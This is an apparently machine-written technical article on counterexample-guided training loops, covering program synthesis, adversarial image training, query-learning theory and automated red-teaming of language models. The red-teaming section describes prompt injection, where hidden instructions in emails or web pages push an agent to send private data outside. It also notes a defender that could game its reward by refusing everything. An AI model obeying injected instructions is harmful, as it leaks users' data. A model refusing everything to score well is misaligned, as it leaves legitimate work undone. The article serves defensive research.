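# What makes a counterexample useful when training a model to meet a specification

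## How a counterexample loop works

A counterexample is an input on which a model breaks a requirement that its developers stated in advance. Several fields train or repair models by collecting such inputs. A search finds an input on which the current model fails, an algorithm changes the model to handle that input correctly, and the search starts again on the changed model. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do, has worked this way since the 2000s. Machine-learning researchers use the same loop to make image classifiers resist tampered pictures, and AI companies use it to make language models resist people who try to trick them. Which counterexamples to look for matters because searching takes a lot of effort, and correcting one failure can help a model much more than correcting another.

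### Definitions

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines specifications and counterexamples for neural networks, and its definitions fit the other fields with small changes. The simplest *specification* pairs a set of inputs $X$ with a set of permitted outputs $Y$, and a model meets it when every input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$. A longer specification consists of several such pairs. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, $X$ might contain every picture that differs from a particular picture of a 7 by at most a slight change to each pixel, and $Y$ every output in which no other digit scores higher than 7. A *counterexample* is then a picture in $X$ for which the network scores another digit higher than 7.

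A *satisfaction function*, written $f_{\mathrm{Sat}}$, turns the model's output into a number that is negative exactly when the output breaks the specification. For the digit reader, the score for 7 minus the best score among the other nine digits will do. How far the number lies below zero gives the severity of the violation. With such a function in hand, checking a model becomes a minimisation problem:

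$$\min_{x \in X} f_{\mathrm{Sat}}(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x))$$

Here $\mathrm{net}_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$. The network meets its specification if the minimum is zero or more. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is the worst counterexample.

A counterexample loop has two components. The *learner* proposes a *candidate*, which is a particular program or setting of the parameters, and revises it after each failure. The *searcher* looks for inputs in $X$ on which the candidate fails. Boetius and colleagues call a searcher a *verifier* if it is complete, meaning that it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. If a verifier returns nothing, the candidate is proven correct. A *falsifier* can miss counterexamples, so the candidate may be wrong even if the falsifier returns nothing. Developers still use falsifiers, mostly because they are fast.

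Jha and Seshia (2015) make the same distinction in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, a general account of building programs from examples that calls the searcher an oracle. If the candidate is wrong, the oracle must answer a "correctness query" with a counterexample, but it need only answer a "counterexample query" with one if it can find one.

### One round

Boetius and colleagues write the general loop as two alternating optimisation problems. Suppose the searcher has so far found $N$ counterexamples, $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(N)}$. The learner solves

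$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\mathrm{Sat}}(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x^{(i)})) \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

where $J$ measures whatever else the developers care about, such as the training loss or the distance from the original parameters. The searcher takes the resulting candidate and looks for a violation. If it finds one, the new input joins the list and the learner solves its problem again with one more constraint. If it finds none, the loop stops. In the first round the list is empty, and the learner simply minimises $J$.

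The specification imposes one constraint for every input in $X$, which usually means infinitely many. The loop uses only the few constraints for inputs that the searcher has found, so its result depends on which inputs those are.

One example from the same paper can be worked by hand. The model has a single parameter and outputs $\theta - x$. The specification requires this output to be non-negative for every $x$ from 0 to 1, so the output can serve as its own satisfaction function. $J$ is $|\theta|$, so parameters closer to zero are better. The right answer is $\theta = 1$, the smallest value that keeps $\theta - x$ from going negative at $x = 1$.

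With an empty list, the learner proposes $\theta = 0$, which outputs $-x$ and fails everywhere except at $x = 0$. Suppose the searcher returns $x = 1/6$, where the output is $-1/6$. The learner now needs $\theta - 1/6 \ge 0$, so it proposes $\theta = 1/6$, the value closest to zero that satisfies this. After this first round, the candidate is right for every input up to $1/6$ and wrong above that. Whether later rounds ever reach $\theta = 1$ depends on which inputs the searcher picks.

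In practice, learners often refit without a guarantee that they will fix the counterexamples. In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which trains functions that certify the behaviour of control systems, the learner takes a fixed number of gradient steps from its previous parameters and returns the result, however good the fit. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the same kind of problem, describes the usual practice as adding the counterexamples to the training data. A counterexample then affects the parameters only through the loss, not as a hard constraint, so the refitted function may well still violate the specification at that point.

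The learner can also be a language model. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had language models infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The learner sees strings labelled by whether a hidden pattern matches them, then proposes a pattern. The searcher is a true verifier, because software can decide exactly whether two regular expressions match the same strings. If the proposed and hidden patterns do not, the verifier builds an automaton for the strings that only one of them matches, samples some, and adds them to the learner's prompt.

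The refit was the weak point because the models sometimes returned patterns that contradicted examples already in the prompt or were not valid expressions. Liu and colleagues therefore added an inner loop that checks each proposal against every counterexample so far and sends it back with the errors marked. The whole system solved 38.1% and 74.1% of the hardest tasks in their two collections, compared with 3.2% and 38.9% for ordinary prompting.

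Keeping old counterexamples matters as much as finding new ones, because a change that fixes one failure can bring back another. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026), a language model edits a program that predicts how computer networks route traffic, and the system reruns the program on all past scenarios after every edit.

### Program synthesis: CEGIS

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, is the form of the loop closest to the general scheme. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues built it in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006) for programmers who know the outline of a fast program but don't want to work out the details. The programmer writes a slow, straightforward program as the specification, and a "sketch" of the fast one with holes in place of the hard parts. A candidate is a choice of values for the holes. A violation is an input on which the completed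 sketch and the slow program return different results.

The learner and the searcher are both SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The learner looks for hole values that make the sketch agree with the slow program on every input collected so far. The collection starts with one random input. The searcher then keeps those hole values fixed and looks for an input on which the completed sketch and the slow program disagree.

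In one of their examples, the program must isolate the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so 1010 0111 should give 0000 1000. The sketch is `~(x + a) & (x + b)`, with holes $a$ and $b$. It adds $a$ to the input and flips every bit of the sum, separately adds $b$ to the input, and keeps the bits that are 1 in both results. Suppose the words have four bits and the first random input is 0000, for which the correct answer is 0001. The values $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ produce 0001, so the learner may propose them. But on the input 0001, this candidate returns 0000 when the answer should be 0010. The searcher can report that input, and the learner must now fit both. The values $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ fit both inputs and happen to be right for every word.

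The programs take inputs of bounded length, so the search covers all of them. A SAT solver either finds a disagreement or proves that there is none, which makes the searcher a verifier. If the learner finds no hole values that fit the collected inputs, no completion of the sketch is correct and the programmer has to write a different sketch.

### Adversarial training

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a human eye. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on such altered copies, is the standard response. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work has used:

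$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In the formula, $x$ is an image from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is its correct label. $S$ is the set of permitted alterations, typically all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The searcher performs the inner maximisation, looking for the permitted alteration $\delta$ that gives the highest loss. The learner then performs the outer minimisation, adjusting the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on these altered images.

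The usual searcher is projected gradient descent. It computes the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, takes a step in that direction, moves the image back into the permitted set if the step took it outside, and repeats. The learner is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which trains on the altered images instead of the originals.

A violation here is a wrong label on a permitted alteration, but the searcher maximises the loss, so the worst alteration it finds may still receive the right label. The learner trains on it anyway. Each training step searches again against the current parameters, uses what it finds, and then discards it. Because the loop keeps no list of past counterexamples, only further searching protects the network from failing on an old one again.

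The search is also incomplete. The loss has many local maxima, and gradient steps stop at whichever one they reach. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They grant that isolated alterations with much higher loss could exist where such a search does not reach. Training also did not eliminate the violations the search could find. Their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, but their network for small colour photographs managed only 46%.

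### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before others do. Perez, Huang and colleagues automated it for chatbots in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, gave 18,444 offensive replies to half a million questions. This was only the search half of a loop, because Perez and colleagues suggested repairs, such as removing certain examples from the training data, but did not retrain the target and attack it again.

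*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, the counterexample loop that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6. The loop mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Each round begins with a task for the defending model, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a malicious goal, such as making the agent send private data to an outside address. The attacking model tries drafts on the defender and submits one. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider could not touch. The defender then does its task with the attack in place. Reinforcement learning updates both models, rewarding the attacker if the attack succeeds and the defender if it resists and finishes the task.

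In terms of the general loop, the defender is the learner and the attacker is the searcher, except that here the searcher also learns. The rules on what an attacker may alter define the input set $X$. The output set $Y$ is harder to define. A program can check some of OpenAI's tasks, such as whether the defender revealed a PIN, but others need another language model as judge. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to score from 0 to 1 how fully a reply serves a harmful request. The attacker's reward rises with that score, and the defender receives one minus the score. A defender could maximize this reward by refusing every request, so the training also includes harmless requests and rewards helpful answers to them.

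The search is far from complete, because an attacker can try only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Unlike the other two searchers, this one can also mislabel the replies it finds. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier flags harmless replies and misses harmful ones, so some of the reported counterexamples may not be violations.

### Three measures of usefulness

The simplest measure of a counterexample's usefulness is how many rounds of the loop it saves. Theorists like this measure because it doesn't depend on the hardware. A second measure is total computing time, including the time spent searching for counterexamples. Jha and Seshia analyze a loop's computation in terms of the learner's work per call, the oracle's work per call and the number of rounds. They note that analyses sometimes count only the calls to the oracle and leave out its work, which can take most of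 the time. The largest problem that Solar-Lezama and colleagues solved, part of the AES encryption standard with 32,768 unknown bits, took 655 rounds, with 791 seconds spent fitting candidates and 3,942 seconds spent checking them.

Across their smaller problems, the number of rounds was a poor guide to the time taken. A sketch for counting the 1s in a 16-bit word needed 21 rounds and about 17 minutes, nearly all of it spent on fitting, while one for an error-detecting code needed 255 rounds and 31 seconds. Those are different problems, but Boetius and colleagues made a fairer comparison by repairing the same networks with two versions of one verifier. The version that searched for the worst violation needed fewer rounds more often than the version that stopped at the first violation, but on the larger networks the latter usually finished sooner.

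The third measure is how the corrected model behaves on inputs that nobody searched. This matters less when the searcher is a verifier, because a clean result then covers every input in $X$, though it doesn't show how the repair affected the model elsewhere. For a falsifier, it is the most important measure, because most inputs a deployed model receives will be ones the search never tried. Wallace and colleagues measured this by training GPT-5.6 only on the weaker half of a set of attacks and holding out the stronger half for evaluation, along with whole categories of task. The model's success rate on these held-out tests rose above 50%, and reached 89% on the best of them.

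A searcher can find many violations and still do badly on this third measure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke into 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the target model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks. At worst, attacks succeeded on 47.5% of attempts against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the other copy. The test was small, with 19 and 11 successes out of 40 tasks, and the researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection produced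 the weaker defence in three of the four versions of the experiment.

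## How many candidates one counterexample rules out

A loop ends in few rounds if each counterexample rules out many of the candidates that the learner could still propose. One way to score a counterexample is to take the candidates that fit all the earlier counterexamples and calculate what share of them it contradicts. If every counterexample contradicts half, ten are enough to cut 1,000 candidates to one. A learner whose counterexamples each contradict only the current candidate has to go through the candidates one at a time.

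### Equivalence queries

Most of the theory uses a model from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). The learner tries to identify an unknown set, the *target*, from a known *class* of sets. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a member of the class. The searcher, which later papers call a teacher, answers yes if the proposal equals the target. Otherwise it returns an element that is in exactly one of the two sets.

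Angluin uses poker as an example. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A learner might propose that the first hand wins exactly when it has two or three cards of equal value. The searcher could answer with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand meets this condition but loses.

In this version of the general loop, the specification requires a candidate to agree with the target on every input, and the searcher is a verifier. Liu and colleagues gave language models a regular-expression task of this form.

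Angluin lets the searcher return any counterexample, so a guarantee for the learner has to hold even if the searcher picks the least helpful one every time. The standard example of the worst case is the class of *singletons*. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 points is positive and the learner has to find it, which gives 1,000 candidates. If the learner proposes point 3 and the target is point 7, the only counterexamples are 3, which the proposal wrongly marks as positive, and 7, which it wrongly marks as negative. Returning 7 identifies the target and rules out the other 999 candidates, while returning 3 rules out only one.

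A hostile searcher always returns the point the learner has just proposed. Its answers are consistent with every point the learner hasn't tried, so it doesn't need to choose a target beforehand. The learner may need $n-1$ queries for $n$ points, or 999 for 1,000 points.

If the searcher picks one of the two points at random, each counterexample has an even chance of being the target. The learner therefore finds the target after about two counterexamples on average, as Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*. The average would also be about two with a million points. The chance that ten counterexamples all miss the target is less than one in a thousand. The first counterexample removes either 1 candidate or 999, so on average it rules out half the class.

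### The halving algorithm

A learner can also protect itself against a hostile searcher by making better proposals. For every input, the *halving algorithm* proposes the answer that most of the remaining candidates give. Any counterexample the searcher picks is then an input on which the majority was wrong, so it rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. With $N$ candidates, the learner needs at most $\log_2 N$ counterexamples, which means at most nine for 1,000 candidates.

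The majority-vote algorithm does even better when each of the 1,000 candidates is a singleton, a set containing one point. At every point, 999 candidates vote negative, so the algorithm proposes the empty set. This differs from the target only at the target's one point. The searcher therefore has to return that point, which rules out the other 999 candidates, as Chase and Freitag (2019) note in *Bounds in Query Learning*.

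The empty set isn't in the class, though, because every candidate has exactly one positive point. So the halving algorithm can propose something that no allowed model computes. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning how a user ranks some items. Suppose three rankings of A, B and C remain: ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking, and a user who wanted one would reject the result.

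Developers of trained models have practical reasons to stay inside the class too. An update normally changes the parameters of a fixed architecture, so the result is something that architecture can compute. Braverman and colleagues add that staying inside the class keeps the model efficient to run, which matters a lot for a large model with many users.

The halving algorithm also has to keep track of which candidates remain, and Angluin calls an explicit list infeasible for most problems. Some classes of candidates don't need one. In one of her examples, the candidates are logical formulas that join clauses with "and", where each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". With 20 variables there are at most 68,921 clauses, but the number of ways to combine them has more than 20,000 digits. The learner starts with the formula that contains every clause and deletes the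 clauses that each counterexample contradicts. Angluin shows that the resulting formula, which is itself an allowed proposal, always equals the majority vote of the remaining formulas. Each counterexample therefore rules out at least half of them, although the learner only handles a list of clauses.

### Random counterexamples

In most classes, a learner can match the speed of halving with proposals from inside the class only if the searcher is less hostile. In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) have the searcher draw its counterexample at random, from a known distribution over the inputs on which the proposal is wrong. Their algorithm finds the target in any class of $n$ candidates with at most $\log_2 n$ proposals on average, all from inside the class. A hostile searcher can force a number of proposals proportional to $n$.

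*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) gives a shorter argument for why randomness helps so much. If two candidates, $h$ and $c$, disagree on an input $x$, every candidate disagrees with at least one of them on $x$. So the share of candidates that $x$ rules out if $c$ is the target and the share it rules out if $h$ is the target add up to at least 100%. For the singletons 3 and 7, the input 3 rules out one candidate if the target is 7 and the other 999 if the target is 3.

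The learner doesn't know whether $h$ or $c$ is the target. But suppose somebody drew the target at random from known probabilities. The learner can then update those probabilities after each counterexample and draw its own proposal from them. This makes it as likely to propose $h$ when the target is $c$ as to propose $c$ when the target is $h$, so each round rules out at least half the remaining candidates on average.

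Bhatia's other algorithm works for any fixed target. It proposes the member of the class that agrees most often with the majority vote. The algorithm is guaranteed to remove only a quarter of the candidates per round on average, so its bound on the number of rounds is about 2.4 times that of Angluin and Dohrn. But each round takes much less computation, because the computation grows with the number of candidates rather than with its square.

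In a simulation, Bhatia had the algorithm match a new user to one of up to 100,000 existing users by their tastes in 5,000 films. The searcher answered each proposal with a random film that the proposal got wrong. The algorithm needed ten or fewer counterexamples on average. A learner that proposed an arbitrary user among those still consistent with the answers did much worse, even though Bhatia let it stop once it was right about 99% of the films. The searcher used the same rule for both learners, so the difference came from what they proposed.

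Bhatia also proves a bound for learners that choose arbitrarily. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any learner whose proposals fit all the counterexamples so far reaches an error below $\epsilon$ within a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

where $|H|$ is the number of candidates. This is no better than the standard bound for a learner that makes no proposals and just receives random labelled examples. Bhatia found that surprising, since a counterexample ought to be worth more than a random example. The explanation he gives is that a learner can keep making proposals whose counterexamples rule out very little.

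### Symmetric searchers and the Littlestone dimension

Braverman and colleagues show that the searcher only has to be *symmetric*, not necessarily random. A searcher is symmetric if, for any two candidates $h$ and $c$, it returns the same input when the learner proposes $h$ and the target is $c$ as when the learner proposes $c$ and the target is $h$. If the searcher uses randomness, each input must have the same probability in both cases. A random searcher is symmetric, but the hostile searcher isn't, because for the singletons 3 and 7 it returns whichever number the learner proposed.

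A searcher that checks the inputs in a fixed order, such as from simplest to most complex, is also symmetric. It returns the first input on which the proposal and the target differ. Suppose it checks the 1,000 points in numerical order and the target is point 600. If the learner proposes point 1, the two first differ at point 1, and the counterexample rules out one candidate. If the learner proposes point 1,000, they first differ at point 600, and the counterexample rules out everything except the target. A learner that knows the order should therefore start with the last point.

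The number of candidates is a poor guide to how many rounds a class needs. With random counterexamples, some classes of $n$ candidates need about $\log_2 n$ rounds, while the singletons need about two however many there are. Braverman and colleagues instead use the *Littlestone dimension*, which they define with a tree. Each node above the bottom level holds an input and has two branches, labelled with different answers. The class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some candidate gives all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension $d$ is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

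The singletons have $d = 1$, because one point can split them, but if that point turns out to be positive, only one candidate is left. The class of all yes-or-no labellings of ten inputs has $d = 10$. The dimension is at most $\log_2$ of the number of candidates. Chase and Freitag restate Littlestone's result that a learner that may propose any set needs exactly $d + 1$ queries in the worst case against a hostile searcher, counting the final correct one.

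Braverman and colleagues' main theorem says that a learner whose proposals must come from the class can finish within $2d + 1$ proposals on average, if the class is finite and the searcher is symmetric. For the singletons, the bound is three proposals, two that draw counterexamples and then the right answer. They also show that every class has a symmetric searcher that forces at least $d/2$ proposals on average, so the number needed is of order $d$. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023) had already proved a bound of $2d$ for random counterexamples.

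For the proof, suppose the remaining candidates have dimension $m$, and group them by their answer on an input $x$. If two groups both had dimension $m$, each would shatter a tree of depth $m$. Putting $x$ above the two trees would then make a shattered tree of depth $m + 1$, which is impossible because the remaining candidates only have dimension $m$. So whenever $h$ and $c$ disagree on $x$, learning the right answer lowers the dimension if $h$ is the target, if $c$ is the target, or in both cases.

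Let $P(h,c)$ be the probability that the dimension fails to drop when the learner proposes $h$ and the target is $c$. A symmetric searcher picks $x$ in the same way if the two change places, so

$$P(h,c) + P(c,h) \le 1$$

Imagine a game in which the learner chooses $h$ to make $P$ small and an opponent chooses $c$ to make it large. If the learner knew the opponent's probabilities for choosing each $c$, it could copy them, and the inequality would keep the average of $P$ at one half or less. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a finite game, a player can guarantee the same result without knowing the opponent's probabilities. So the learner can choose $h$ at random in a way that lowers the dimension with probability at least one half, whatever the target is. Each drop takes at most two rounds on average, and after at most $d$ drops only one candidate remains.

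### Counterexamples without the right answer

So far, each counterexample has come with the right answer. Braverman and colleagues also study a learner that is told only that it was wrong on $x$, as when a user flags a chatbot's reply without writing a better one. With two possible answers nothing changes, because if one is wrong the other is right. With $k$ possible answers, they show that the learner needs at most on the order of $d \cdot k \log k$ proposals on average.

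The extra factor is easiest to see in the class used to show that some problems do take this long. An input is a list of $d$ whole numbers from 0 to $k-1$, where $k$ is prime. Each candidate multiplies the numbers by its own fixed weights, adds the results and gives the remainder after dividing by $k$. With $d = 3$ and $k = 11$, there are 1,330 candidates if the weights can't all be zero. On a typical input, about one candidate in eleven gives any particular answer. If the learner finds out the right answer, it keeps only the 120 or so candidates that gave it. If it finds out only that its own answer was wrong, it can discard only the candidates that gave the same answer, which leaves about 1,210.

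In general, the logarithm of the number of candidates starts at about $d \log k$, and each unlabelled counterexample lowers it by about $1/k$, which gives about $d \cdot k \log k$ rounds. Some classes need fewer rounds, and Braverman and colleagues leave open how to work out the exact number for a particular class.

A judge in automated red-teaming that only marks replies as harmful puts the learner in a similar position. But there are so many possible replies that the bound is useless. The learner's problem is easier in one way, because many replies would be acceptable, whereas the theorem assumes a single right answer for each input.

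### Why the class has to be finite

Suppose the singletons now run over all the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The Littlestone dimension is still 1. Let the searcher pick randomly between the two points of disagreement, with each whole number given half the weight of the one before. If the learner proposes 3 and the target is 20, the searcher is 131,072 times as likely to return 3 as to return 20. However the learner chooses its proposals, there are targets so far out that nearly every counterexample is the latest proposal. Braverman and colleagues conclude that no limit on the expected number of rounds holds for every target.

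A searcher that checks the points in numerical order causes the same trouble. With 1,000 points the learner could propose the last one, but that is impossible when there are infinitely many. The game in the proof becomes a contest to name the larger number, for which the minimax theorem fails. Chase and colleagues recover a bound of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors, by also drawing the target at random from a known distribution. Very distant targets are then too rare to affect the average much.

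### What carries over to neural networks

On a computer, the networks with a given architecture form a finite class, since each parameter has finitely many possible values. But the class is so large that the bounds are of little use. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so the bound of Angluin and Dohrn would be 32 million counterexamples. Their learner would also have to compare all those settings with one another before every proposal. Bhatia suggests sampling to reduce this computation, but Angluin had already pointed out that it is hard to sample fairly from the remaining candidates. Training a network several times from different starting points produces several networks that fit the data, but they are not guaranteed to be a fair sample.

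The Littlestone dimension is infinite even for tiny networks if the parameters can be any real numbers, so it doesn't give a smaller number. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) considers a single neuron that takes one number and outputs yes or no. Suppose it outputs yes above some threshold. A hostile searcher can return the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still be, and declare the learner's answer there wrong. The range halves each time but never runs out, so the searcher can repeat this indefinitely. For networks that output a number instead, *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) finds that several one-layer types can be learned with a finite total error. With two or more layers, no learner can guarantee this, even if the network has only a few neurons.

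Daniely and colleagues get finite bounds on the number of mistakes by assuming that no input lies within a distance $\gamma$ of the point where a first-layer neuron's output changes. Under this assumption, a hostile searcher can still force a number of mistakes exponential in the input dimension for some networks. If the assumption holds for every neuron in every layer, the bound no longer depends on the input dimension and grows as $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$ for a network with $L$ layers. For two layers and $\gamma = 0.1$, this expression equals ten billion.

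The Littlestone dimension also limits what adversarial training could guarantee. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that doesn't know which alterations of an image are permitted, but can ask a perfect attacker for one that fools its current classifier. They prove that such a learner can succeed for every set of alterations exactly when its class of classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension. For an imperfect attacker such as projected gradient descent, they prove a guarantee only against future attacks by the same attacker, and only if it doesn't adapt. Their algorithms are also much more complicated than ordinary adversarial training, for which they knew of no formal guarantee.

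Gradient attacks don't fit the symmetric model either. They follow the loss of the current network, so they would generally return a different input if the current and correct networks were swapped. The learner of Braverman and colleagues also needs a description of how the searcher chooses counterexamples, which is unrealistic when the searcher is another model still in training. Bhatia's bound for arbitrary learners has weaker requirements, but it still needs random counterexamples and proposals that fit every earlier one, and adversarial training usually provides neither. Even if it did, the bound for the million-parameter network at an error of 1% would be in the billions.

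Part of the theory does carry over, because the learner's choice of proposal still affects how much the next counterexample can rule out. The one-parameter model of Boetius and colleagues, which outputs $\theta - x$ and must not go negative for any $x$ from 0 to 1, has no list of candidates to count. But a counterexample at $x$ rules out every $\theta$ below $x$, so we can measure the length of the excluded interval instead. After the counterexample at $1/6$, the learner moved only to $\theta = 1/6$, so the searcher could return an input just above $1/6$ and rule out almost nothing more. Had the learner moved to $\theta = 1/2$, which also fits the first counterexample, any new counterexample would have been above $1/2$ and would have ruled out at least the interval from $1/6$ to $1/2$.

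## Genuine violations and correct answers

Counting the candidates a counterexample rules out makes sense only if the counterexample is genuine and comes with the right answer. The searcher may report an input on which the model complies with the specification, or one that could never occur, so that a failure there does no harm. The failure may also be real, but the learner may get the wrong correction.

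When a loop keeps every counterexample as a hard constraint, a wrong correction can permanently rule out the right solution. In the program that isolates the rightmost 0 of a binary word, the right values for the holes were $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which turn 0001 into 0010. If the searcher had attached the answer 0000 to the input 0001, those values would have broken a constraint, and the learner could never have proposed them again. Program synthesis mostly avoids this problem because the searcher gets the answer by running the slow program, but image classifiers and chatbots have no such program.

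### Solvers that work to a tolerance

Formal loops for control systems often produce counterexamples that are not violations. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trains a controller, such as one that lands a drone, together with a *Lyapunov function* that proves the controller works. This function assigns each state of the system a number, much like an energy. The number is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the system moves, so the system must settle at the target. A counterexample is a state other than the target where the number isn't positive or doesn't fall.

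Their searcher is dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers. It is *δ-complete*, meaning that it either proves a formula has no solution or returns a point that satisfies a version of the formula loosened by a small amount δ. A proof that no violation exists is therefore exact, but a returned point may satisfy only the loosened formula. With δ = 0.001, dReal could report a state where the energy falls at a rate of 0.0005, even though that state meets the specification, which only requires the energy to fall.

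*Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) suggests trying again with a smaller δ. This works if the candidate satisfies the specification with some margin. A Lyapunov function has no margin near the target, where its value and its rate of decrease both shrink to zero. As *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out, the target state satisfies the loosened formula for every positive δ, so reducing δ never removes the false alarm there. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a tiny ball around the target from the search and make δ much smaller than the ball. Their proof doesn't cover states inside the ball, which they consider physically insignificant.

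In the training loop of *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), fitting a spurious counterexample can't corrupt the final proof. The solver returns only a state, and the learner computes the loss there. If the candidate already meets the specification at that state, the loss is zero and the state has no effect. The paper also describes adding points that may not be violations, because a learner that receives one or two counterexamples at a time tends to overfit them.

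The loop can get stuck, though. Suppose the learner has reached the right answer, $\theta = 1$, for the one-parameter model $\theta - x$. A solver with δ = 0.01 may still report $x = 1$, because the output there, 0, is less than 0.01. The constraint $\theta - 1 \ge 0$ already holds, so the learner proposes $\theta = 1$ again, and this can repeat forever. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* analyses a stall of this kind, in which gradient steps stop changing the model once the learner's loss is zero. Its remedy is to train the learner to satisfy its constraint with a margin based on what the verifier requires. In the example, requiring an output of at least 0.01 gives $\theta = 1.01$, which passes the check but is slightly further from zero than necessary.

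An exact solver avoids these false alarms, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) provides one for networks built from linear pieces. But exact solving can take so much computation that designers choose to give up exactness. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) discusses a condition that applies only where a function equals zero. Loosening "equals zero" makes the solver's problem easier, but the solver can then return points where the function isn't zero and the condition doesn't apply.

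### Alterations that change the right answer

Adversarial training gives every permitted alteration of an image the original's label. This is correct as long as no permitted alteration changes what the image shows, which the limit on pixel changes is supposed to ensure. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. At the time, researchers were training MNIST classifiers to withstand changes of 0.3 or 0.4 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

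For each test image, their program searched slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits for the closest match. It then moved the test image as far towards that match as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit. With a limit of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 of 100 images, and the alterations made by hand succeeded on 88%.

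One of the classifiers they tested came with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no alteration within 0.4 could make it give a label different from the original image's label. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

The proof was valid for the written specification, which required every image within 0.4 of a 3 to count as a 3. Whoever wrote it presumably wanted a classifier that reads digits as people do, and people read some of those images as 5s. A loop can therefore end with a valid proof of the written specification and a classifier that doesn't meet the intended one. It can also make the classifier worse. If the classifier correctly reads one of these images as a 5, it violates the written specification, so the searcher reports the image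 and the learner trains the classifier to call it a 3.

The other results fit this explanation. On the 21 images whose digit the program had changed within a limit of 0.3, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained with the same limit never did. The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers with increasing limits, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even classifiers trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an ordinary one.

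Choosing a better measure of distance can't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

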